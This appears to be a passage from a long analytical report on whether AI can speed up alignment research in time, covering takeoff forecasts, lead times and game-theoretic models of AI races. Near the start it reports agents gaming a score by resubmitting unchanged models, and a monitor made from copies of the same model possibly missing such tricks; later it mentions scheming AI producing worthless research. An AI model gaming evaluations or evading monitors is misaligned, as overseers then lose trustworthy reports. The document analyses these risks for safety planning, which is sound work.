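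Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its advantage is luck. The human participants may not have been the strongest researchers in the field, and they had less time and incentive than staff at a leading AI company.

A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. But Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the suspicious attempts, and a model may miss the same tricks as its copies.

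In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is the closest of these tests to the real plan, in which a model helps align its successor. However, the audit covered only the ten failures, and Sonnet 5 had been optimizing the model's score on it.

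Fast feedback explains much of the agents' speed. The 6.4 hours also exclude the time people had already spent choosing the failures and finding and validating benchmarks. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI works for days, which would make each attempt slower. If one attempt took a week instead of half an hour, five agents would need about seven months for 150 attempts.

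The second experiment had no automatic score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed from what was expected. The agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing power for each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work.

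Both papers were rejected, with scores of two and one out of six. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and started with ideas much like the authors' own, but they gave up on promising ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time defending a negative result.

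AI reviewers noticed many of the faults the experts later criticized. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims, and neither started over with a new approach. Both left more than half of their AI budget unspent, so a lack of time or money does not explain the failure. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used up its budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

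Two research questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the team had already said they doubted AI would soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and plan to test newer models. The finding is therefore better evidence about Opus 4.8 than about the systems that will be available when a safe window opens.

Even so, the contrast between the experiments is relevant to s. Opus 4.8 could replace weeks of human trial and error when a program checked whether each attempt had worked. Without such a program, a person would still have had to decide which idea deserved a better test and when to start over. Those decisions take few of a project's hours, but the rest of the work is of little use if they are wrong.

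### Whether capability research speeds up more

A large speed-up in alignment research is no help if AI speeds up capability research by just as much. Suppose the safe window would last two years if people did all the research. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast, the window shrinks to 2.4 months. If AI can't speed up 10% of alignment research (s = 10%) but makes the rest 50 times as fast (k = 50), alignment research goes about 8.5 times as fast overall. The window then fits only the amount of research people would do in 20 months, which is less than they could have done in the original two years without AI. At s = 1%, it would fit almost seven years' worth.

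Capability research is probably easier to automate than alignment research, because its researchers can often judge their work by benchmark scores and can train AI directly on those scores. Chen and colleagues' own results are encouraging, but they still expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to obtain.

The main counterargument is that capability research needs more computing power. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often use much less, and the half-hour training runs on one GPU are an example. A company with a million AI researchers would still have to share its chips among their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the effect of this limit depends on how well labour can replace computing power. If better AI workers can't make up for missing experiments, the supply of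 chips limits capability research however good the workers become.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast a company should develop AI, assumes that quadrupling the computing power for capability research only doubles its speed. On that assumption, a tenfold speed-up from computing power alone would take a hundred times as much. If such limits kept the capability speed-up to threefold in the earlier example, the window would last eight months and hold more than five and a half years of alignment research, even with s at 10%.

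Limited computing power may not slow capability research that much. In one scenario from the same model, AI that outperforms top experts does capability research ten times as fast as AI that has only just automated coding, with the same computing power. Better judgement about which experiments to run can partly make up for running fewer of them.

Alignment research could also come to need much more computing power. Carlsmith points out that if ordinary pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, tended to produce schemers, researchers might have to repeat that stage many times to find a safer method. AI researchers also need chips to run, so a company can limit the labour available for safety work by giving it few chips. In the scenario, half of the computing power goes to capability research and 5% to safety. If safety research responded to computing power as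 capability research does, a tenth of the chips would give it about a third of the speed.

The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed would slow both capability and alignment research if both depend on open-ended judgement. They say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on it. If companies can make most of their progress by improving measurable scores, automated capability research could advance quickly while alignment research is held up until people decide what its results mean.

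## Both time requirements at slow and fast takeoff

To work out how much time it has, a project needs to know both the size of its lead and how long AI will take to go from useful to dangerous. A faster transition affects a pivotal act and automated alignment research differently.

### One clock for both plans

Suppose the leading project gets its first AI able to do useful alignment research at month 0. At full speed, the project would reach dangerous AI W months later. Here W is the calendar time to cross the safe window, not the window's width in capability. The nearest careless rival follows the same path L months behind and never stops. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows W and real rivals don't stay a fixed time behind.

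Automated alignment research has W months if the leader never stops. If the leader stops just short of building a dangerous system, the research has W + L months, until the rival builds one, as in the earlier calculation.

If Yudkowsky is right that no weak pivotal act exists, a pivotal act requires an AI that is already at the dangerous level. The leader can't have such an AI before month W, and the rival will have one at month W + L. The leader has only the L months in between for the act and for any safety work that can't start until it has built the system.

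With a lead of four months and a window of 12 months, there are 16 months for the research and four for the act. If progress is ten times as fast, the window shrinks to 1.2 months, or about five weeks, which leaves 5.2 months for the research and still four for the act. The table also covers a lead of six weeks, roughly what the public record supports for one American company over another, and a lead of eight months, which is within the estimates for the United States over China.

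| Lead (months) | Window (months) | Research if the leader stops | Research if it doesn't stop | Pivotal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | 13.5 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 8 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 8 |

A company with a four-month lead that refuses to halt loses a quarter of its research time in a slow takeoff and more than three-quarters in a fast one.

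Where the leader stops inside the window doesn't affect the deadline, because the rival arrives at month W + L anyway. But stopping too late does matter, especially when progress is fast. At ten times the ordinary speed, a leader that stops a week late overshoots by ten weeks of ordinary progress.

### What a lead is worth when progress is fast

At ten times the ordinary speed, a four-month lead equals 40 months of ordinary progress. When the rival gets its first research-capable AI at month 4, a leader that never stopped is 28 months of ordinary progress past the point of danger. In the slow case, the same leader would be only a third of the way through the window. A fast takeoff therefore makes a lead more decisive, as Bostrom argued, but shortens the time for research.

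A faster takeoff shortens the lead a pivotal act needs. Suppose the leader can override everyone else only if its AI is 30 months of ordinary progress ahead. At ordinary speed, it would need a 30-month lead, far longer than any measured lead. At ten times that speed, it would need three months, so a leader four months ahead would have one month to spare for the safety delay. At 20 times, the same leader would have two and a half months to spare.

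A lead of a few months may be decisive only in a fast takeoff, when the leader has very little time to make its system safe. If takeoff is ten times faster, each extra month of safety work uses up as much of the leader's advantage as ten months would at the ordinary speed. To keep the same advantage, the leader would have to finish its safety work ten times faster too, and any part that depends on people reviewing results probably won't speed up that much.

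### Changing the assumptions

The model keeps the lead at four months in both cases because the rival doesn't have the leader's AI and has to cover the last four months before the window at the old speed. If the leader sold access to its AI and this made the rival's work ten times as fast too, the rival would cover those four months in 12 days. The first dangerous system would then appear after 1.6 months instead of 5.2, even if the leader stopped.

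A halt provides more time if the rival depends on the leader's work. Kokotajlo, who now leads AI Futures Project, argued in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that China largely does. If half of the rival's progress depends on new work by the leader, and that work stops reaching it when the leader halts, the rival needs eight months to make up four months of progress. That leaves 20 months for the research in the slow case and 9.2 months in the fast one.

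If a careless thief copies the leader's model inside the window and has enough chips to continue at the leader's pace, the thief reaches danger at month W and the leader loses its lead. The research budget falls from 16 months to 12 in the slow case and from 5.2 to 1.2 in the fast one. In both cases, the leader loses the four months it had for a pivotal act. If the theft happens while the leader is halted at the edge of danger, the thief could have a dangerous system almost at once.

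A rival with more computing power is a greater threat in a slow takeoff. Suppose it enters the window four months after the leader but crosses it twice as fast. If the leader needs 12 months to cross, the rival needs six and becomes dangerous at month 10, two months before the leader finishes crossing. If the leader needs only 1.2 months, the rival becomes dangerous at month 4.6, and the leader, having crossed at month 1.2, has 3.4 months for a pivotal act. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* includes a slow branch in which superintelligence is about 18 months away when AI reaches superhuman coding ability. China takes the lead in that time, largely by building more computing power. At that pace, a rival starting four months behind would need to be only about 30% faster to catch up.

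A pivotal act could begin earlier if it needed only AI too weak to be dangerous. If the AI available halfway through the window were capable enough, the project would have ten months in the slow case but only 4.6 months in the fast one. Finding a weak pivotal act would therefore add little time if takeoff were fast.

The comparison also changes if alignment research speeds up along with everything else. If research goes at least 3.1 times as fast in the fast case, more of it gets done in those 5.2 months than in the 16 months of the slow case. An AI that makes part of the work ten times as fast achieves this if no more than a quarter of the work stays at its old speed, by the formula for work that AI can only partly speed up.

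More research may still not be enough. In the same interview, Kokotajlo said that solving alignment would take more than three months and probably more than a year. He thought that a decade would probably be too short if only people did the research, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers of human ability, thinking 100 times as fast as people, might plausibly do it in a few years. He expected that a project would have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps repeat training runs with a different design.

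If he is right, 5.2 months is too short, and 16 months is enough only if the work takes little more than a year. But he did not explain how he reached his estimate, which covers the whole path to superintelligence. A project that only had to make the next generation of AI trustworthy could need less time.

### How long the passage might take

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is one of the most detailed attempts to estimate takeoff. It starts from the trend in how long a coding task AI can complete, which the nonprofit METR measures by the time a person would need. The forecasters extend this trend to the level at which they guess AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. They then simulate how quickly AI gains "research taste", the skill of choosing good directions and experiments, and how quickly AI improves once human researchers are obsolete. The simulation ends at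 superintelligence, defined as AI that surpasses the best humans by twice as much as the best humans surpass the median professional.

In simulations using forecaster Eli Lifland's settings, AI went from replacing all coders to superintelligence in under a year 26% of the time, and in under three years 43% of the time. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. His forecast leaves a 40% chance that the transition takes longer than three years.

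AI may be useful for alignment research before it can replace every coder, and it may become dangerous well before it is superintelligent, so neither of Lifland's milestones marks the start or end of the safe window. His forecast is easy to reconcile with a 12-month window but harder to reconcile with a five-week one, because even in the fastest simulations, AI took months to go from matching the best human researcher to superintelligence. AI could become dangerous early in that period, though.

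Much of the uncertainty in the model comes from whether AI can keep accelerating by improving its research taste alone. In the median case it can't, and each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17% of them, each doubling takes at most about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 45 months in the median case and about 17 months if each took 70% as long as the one before. Growth in computing power would shorten both times.

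The same group's earlier forecast, AI 2027, predicted a faster takeoff, with superhuman coding ability in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. The newer model predicts a slower takeoff mainly because the forecasters now estimate the growth of research taste from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability on other measures. The AI Futures Project describes only some of the model's settings as grounded in data and the rest as intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo thought the model was the best of its kind but trusted it less on takeoff than on when AI will automate coding. He doubted that another year would bring much evidence about takeoff.

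Most of the group's revisions since then concern when takeoff begins. In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July, his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. In AI Futures Project's story *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments don't act. That would be one to two years after Kokotajlo's median for automated research. This estimate is very rough, because it combines one person's median with a date from a story.

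Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled AI that improves its own software without more chips. They relied mainly on past gains in how efficiently AI systems reach the same performance. Their result also depends on how far software can improve before reaching a limit. Davidson interviewed people about possible gains beyond the efficiency of the human brain and had others review their guesses. He called these estimates especially speculative and later agreed that a much wider range would be fair, which would make very large explosions more likely.

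Respondents to a 2025 METR survey were more cautious about predicting a sudden acceleration. METR asked them about effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. A threefold speed-up would shorten a 12-month window to four months. Most respondents would presumably have thought the tenfold speed-up very unlikely by 2029, but they answered before companies published most of their figures on automated research.

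### How far AI already speeds up AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several of those figures. Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. The number of lines of code the company's engineers each added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share must have started at 1% or less.

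None of these figures measures how much faster the companies' AI improves. More code does not mean proportionally more progress, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's fourfold figure.

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors used the figures to test for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the company adds no staff or chips. They assumed that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms had both tripled each year. This implies that effort has to grow as fast as efficiency just to keep progress at a steady pace.

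They also estimated that when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, AI gains 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must also multiply research effort by about 2.7, or roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, 6.5 points multiply research effort by only about 1.75, and progress would slow if staff and computing power stopped growing.

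Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and its result could change in either direction. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4%. But they also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and research effort still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and Anthropic's 9% is already above it. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and they think the benefit per point has been rising.

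*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. This is compatible with the newer result, because Cunningham and colleagues measured a period when people still did much of the work. A company could be below the threshold today and pass it when AI takes over the rest.

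Better evidence would have to show how a gain in AI's research ability affects the speed of later AI development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that current tests measure parts of the self-improvement loop but not this causal effect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a controlled trial to measure how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model. They also ask companies to publish their spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, since outsiders have almost no data on the last of these.

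Even knowing that AI progress can't sustain its own acceleration wouldn't guarantee a long safe window. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of AI development it is good at until the other parts hold it back. A short spurt could be enough to cross the window. If the window was nine points wide, as in the earlier invented example, algorithms would have to become about four times as efficient to cross it without more computing power. If efficiency tripled each year, that would take about 15 months. If AI made the work ten times as fast, it would take about six weeks, and a stall immediately afterwards wouldn't change the leader's deadline.

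## Why a leader in a race may not spend its lead on safety

A project can have enough lead to make its AI safe and still decide not to spend that lead on safety. If it hurries, it may win a prize that it doesn't have to share, while a disaster would harm everyone. Economists and political scientists have modeled this choice mathematically. Their models differ on when racing is rational, largely because they assume different things about what the rival does if the leader slows down.

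### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

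A team assigns a value of 1 to its own success, 0 to a disaster, and 1 − e to another team's success, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't mind which team wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking therefore gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ, which is the chance that its own AI works. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It stays behind as long as

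s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can thus afford a safety level of at most Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose 0.3, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.1, which it would prefer to getting nothing. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The second team could still overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 to it (0.5 × 0.6).

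Lower enmity lets the leader take more precautions because the second team slows down too. At an enmity of 1, the second team takes no precautions, so the leader can spend exactly its lead on safety. At 0.4, the second team keeps a safety level of 0.3, and the leader can match that and add its lead of 0.2.

The leader's wish to win is part of the problem. Suppose it cared only about avoiding a disaster and could make a binding public commitment to complete safety. At a gap of 0.2, the second team could then win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be just over 20%. But if the second team didn't believe the commitment and still took no precautions, it would win and certainly cause a disaster.

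### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is 1, going from the lowest capability to the highest helps a team as much as dropping every precaution. When µ is larger, capability matters more than dropping precautions. The table gives results from their formulas for two and five teams.

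| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add danger, partly because the gap between the best two tends to be smaller. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ, which sets how much skill matters, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. *Racing to the Precipice* still favours mergers as the most helpful way to change the number of teams. A 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarized in *Prizes,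 Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), also suggests that more competitors add danger, because splitting an industry among more companies moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that it is close behind. Which kind of knowledge does more harm depends on enmity and µ, as the two-team rows show.

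These results assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory much more likely. Their measure of decisiveness, m, starts at 0, where the winner is random. A team with a score 0.2 above its rival's wins about 55% of the time when m = 1 and about 77% when m = 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each precaution a team skips improves its chances by more.

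Decisiveness (m) also affects whether knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, the race is more dangerous when both states have this knowledge if m is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted about its intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. If the Soviet Union had revealed its real numbers, there might have been less of a race. But the case was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't test their model.

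A fast takeoff would probably make an AI race more decisive, since a lead of a few weeks would be worth more. It might then be dangerous for rivals to know that they are nearly level, and the leading American companies appear to be only weeks apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that states take fewer precautions if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. This fits AI better than the original assumption that only the winner can cause one, because a company can lose control of a system it never releases.

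### When a longer lead or safer technology doesn't help

In the formula Δ/e, a longer lead always makes the winner safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds exceptions in a model where two states learn about a technology step by step. At each point, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the last step can deploy the technology without risk, which gives both states a reason to wait.

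In one example, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. A state with one more step of knowledge can deploy an equally powerful version with only a 1% chance. A laggard that fears defeat may accept the 11% risk, even though it would choose the 1% risk if it caught up. The race can therefore be more dangerous with a clear leader than with a tie.

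A larger lead can make the laggard more reckless when enmity is high and the laggard still has a reasonable chance of winning by cutting corners. If the laggard is too far behind to win, it stops trying, and the risk is often at its lowest. Extending a lead from weeks to months might therefore make a rival more reckless, even if a lead of several years would make it give up. The model has only three levels of knowledge, so it can't show where in a real AI race this would happen.

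Safer technology can also increase the risk of disaster. In Stafford and colleagues' model, when enmity is 0.3 and one state has a lead, both states deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, neither deploys anything unless the laggard catches up, in which case both deploy the weaker version. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would start using a technology they had been avoiding. These results assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither state can do better by changing only its own.

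For automated alignment research, this means that a half-finished method could do harm if it made careless rivals confident enough to deploy. But once the technology is safe enough that everyone deploys the most powerful version anyway, every further improvement reduces the risk. Bitter rivals reach this point sooner because they are already willing to take the risk, so partial safety research is less likely to backfire among them. Even so, lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous in this model.

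### What happens if the leader slows down

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that rivals will race however large the catastrophe is. Suppose that any AI built this year has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, whoever builds it, and that a rival will certainly build one if the leader doesn't. The leader faces the same 30% risk whether it builds or waits, but if it waits, it also gives up the prize. Making the disaster ten times worse doesn't change which option is better for the leader, because it adds the same harm to both.

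The argument holds only if waiting is useless, so it fails if the leader would use the time to build a safer system than its rival's, or if the rival might slow down as well.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which the rival can respond. Both companies can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than a company's top speed. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research. The companies care about a disaster only because it would permanently end both companies' profits.

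If getting ahead of safety research adds little danger, the companies race. If it adds a lot, endless racing is not an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. When the added danger is between these levels, either racing or moving together at the pace of safety research can be an equilibrium, so a company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

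In one example from this middle range, the leader's AI is exactly at the safe limit and the rival's is slightly behind. If the leader slows to the pace of safety research, the rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Slowing down gives the leader an expected payoff, relative to its initial profits, of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The difference is only 1.5%, but a profit-maximizing company would still race.

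Faster safety research encourages restraint here, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model it can encourage recklessness. The two results are compatible because safety research can have different effects. Companies are more willing to try a risky deployment when research makes it somewhat less likely to fail. Faster progress towards complete safety encourages caution because it reduces the profits a company gives up by staying within the safe limit.

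When a leader slows down also matters. An AI that is already ahead of safety research stays dangerous during a pause. If the research is far behind, the leader loses so much by waiting for it to catch up that it races even against a rival that would cooperate. A company that plans to race now and slow down later could therefore find that slowing down is no longer in its interest.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If companies see each other's AI only when it is released, a company that breaks an understanding to hold back can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh show that when danger is intermediate, restraint can last only if companies release an AI soon enough after building it. *Racing to the Precipice* had found that information usually adds danger, but the teams in its model choose their safety levels once and cannot react to each other. Information is more useful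 when a company can respond to a rival's restraint with its own.

A company without rivals might still go too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for profits, the harm that falls on others, and the wish to beat a rival. A merger would remove the last, but the merged company could be just as impatient and would still not bear all the harm of a disaster.

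### Whether the prize is worth racing for

All these models treat winning as a prize. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that a state's usual reasons for wanting the prize are also reasons not to race for it. The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China might attack an American project before it was finished, much as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang later warned. China would be more likely to hold back if it thought it could still win, but for that the race would have to be close, and then neither side would have time to spare for safety.

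They also warn that an AI able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and that such a sudden advantage probably requires the kind of rapid progress that makes control hardest. They add that even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their own country, so a democracy that won the race might not stay democratic.

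Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and to race otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their table gives 2 to the state that held back and 0 to the state that raced. That would make holding back the better choice in every case, so the two numbers must be the wrong way round. With the 2 going to the state that races, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above one in nine.

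That threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth so much in the example. Another example shows how restraint can fail. A government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds, and would refrain only if it could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

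*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both arguments are about states and are weaker for companies. A company can gain a lot from being first even without military dominance, and much of the harm from a war or a coup would fall on other people.

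### Whether companies would put their AI to work on alignment

AI companies assign most of their human researchers to making AI more capable and only a few to alignment. When they have AI as good as those researchers, they will probably divide its labour the same way, leaving only a small share for automated alignment research. If anyone asks them to increase that share, they will answer that a rival is a few months behind, and they can keep giving that answer until their AI is dangerous.

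The claim about human researchers is plausible for the present. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to superalignment was generous for its time, but it still left 80% for everything else.

It is less certain that companies would divide AI labour in the same way. A company may think today's AI is too weak to be very dangerous and plan to change its priorities when that is no longer true. It may also have AI labour to spare if a shortage of chips holds up capability research. But its managers, investors and competitors would be largely the same. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company will change its priorities as promised unless it starts before it has to.

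Competition with a rival is a good reason to limit safety work but a poor reason to keep it very small. Suppose a company has 5% of its researchers on alignment and 95% on capabilities, and needs six months to build its next generation of AI. For simplicity, assume that researchers can switch between the two fields and that capabilities research slows in proportion to the number who leave it.

| Share working on alignment | Time to the next generation | Lead given up | Alignment work done in that time |
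|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 months | None | 1 × |
| 20% | 7.1 months | 1.1 months | 4.75 × |
| 50% | 11.4 months | 5.4 months | 19 × |

Moving from 5% to 20% would produce almost five times as much alignment research and use up about five weeks of lead. A company four months ahead would still have most of its lead, but one six weeks ahead would have almost none left. Moving to 50% would let a rival four months behind overtake. If chips were limiting capability research, moving researchers would reduce the lead by less than the table shows.

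A common reply to the whole objection is that a small share may be enough. Alignment may get harder, but if a company always spends 5% of its resources on it, that 5% will produce more work as automated researchers improve.

AI that makes alignment research more productive also makes capability research more productive. Suppose a company has 50 people working on alignment and builds a new generation of AI every year, so each generation gets 50 researcher-years of alignment work. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as productive, the company does 500 researcher-years of alignment work a year but also builds ten generations, so each generation still gets 50 researcher-years.

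In general, the alignment work per generation is

H × a/c

where H is the present amount, a is the speed-up of alignment research and c is the speed-up of capability research. If a shortage of chips holds c to 3 while a is 10, each generation gets about 167 researcher-years. If human checking holds a to 3 while c is 10, it gets only 15.

The reply therefore holds if H × a/c is at least as much work as the next generation requires. When both fields speed up equally, a constant share is enough only if today's effort is already sufficient and later generations don't need more. If alignment gets harder with each generation, alignment research must speed up more than capability research, or the share must rise. The formula leaves out the possibility that better AI might find a method that no number of human researchers would have found. It also assumes that the work is sound, but a thousand researcher-years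 from a scheming AI could be worth nothing.

### What racing does to each plan

Critch expected a pivotal act to cause fear among competitors, and that fear counts as enmity in these models. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high either because competitors are already hostile or because the technology would give the winner so much power that losing even to a fairly friendly rival is dangerous. A pivotal act gives the winner that kind of power, so it can raise enmity between companies that would otherwise tolerate each other's success.

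A leader can automate alignment research without threatening anyone. If rivals expect to receive the results and carry on with their own projects, enmity could stay lower. But the plan requires the leader to give up part of its lead, and if rivals think that whoever has the best AI will dominate them anyway, they will be just as afraid of losing.

The formula Δ/e gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose complete safety takes a project 12 months longer than building carelessly, and each month of safety work reduces the chance of disaster by the same amount. A four-month lead is then a gap of one third. A pivotal act that takes one month must also fit into the lead, leaving one month less for safety. The table shows the chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster.

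| Lead | Pivotal act, enmity 1 | Research plan, enmity 1 | Research plan, enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 96% | 88% | 69% |
| 4 months | 75% | 67% | 17% |
| 8 months | 42% | 33% | 0% |

The enmity levels are invented, and real safety work may provide most of its benefit in the first month or little until the last. Still, most of the research plan's advantage comes from giving rivals less reason to fear defeat. If enmity is as high as under a pivotal act, the plan has only a small advantage.

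The comparison also leaves out the rival's own AI, which only a pivotal act would prevent. With a lead of four months and an enmity of 0.4, the rival's safety level in the model is 0.5. If the rival still built its AI at that level, and the two outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one of the AIs would cause a disaster would be 58%, compared with 17% for the leader's alone. The rival would have less reason to hurry after losing, and it could make its AI much safer by using the leader's alignment methods, if they were finished and practical to adopt.

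## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

Companies' behaviour is more direct evidence of whether they would use a lead for safety than mathematical models are. Until 2026, they mostly promised to slow down or set resources aside. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped parts of their work several times, at a time when the best American models were only weeks or a few months apart.

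### Promises made in advance

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI explained that it feared a race late in AGI development without enough time for precautions.

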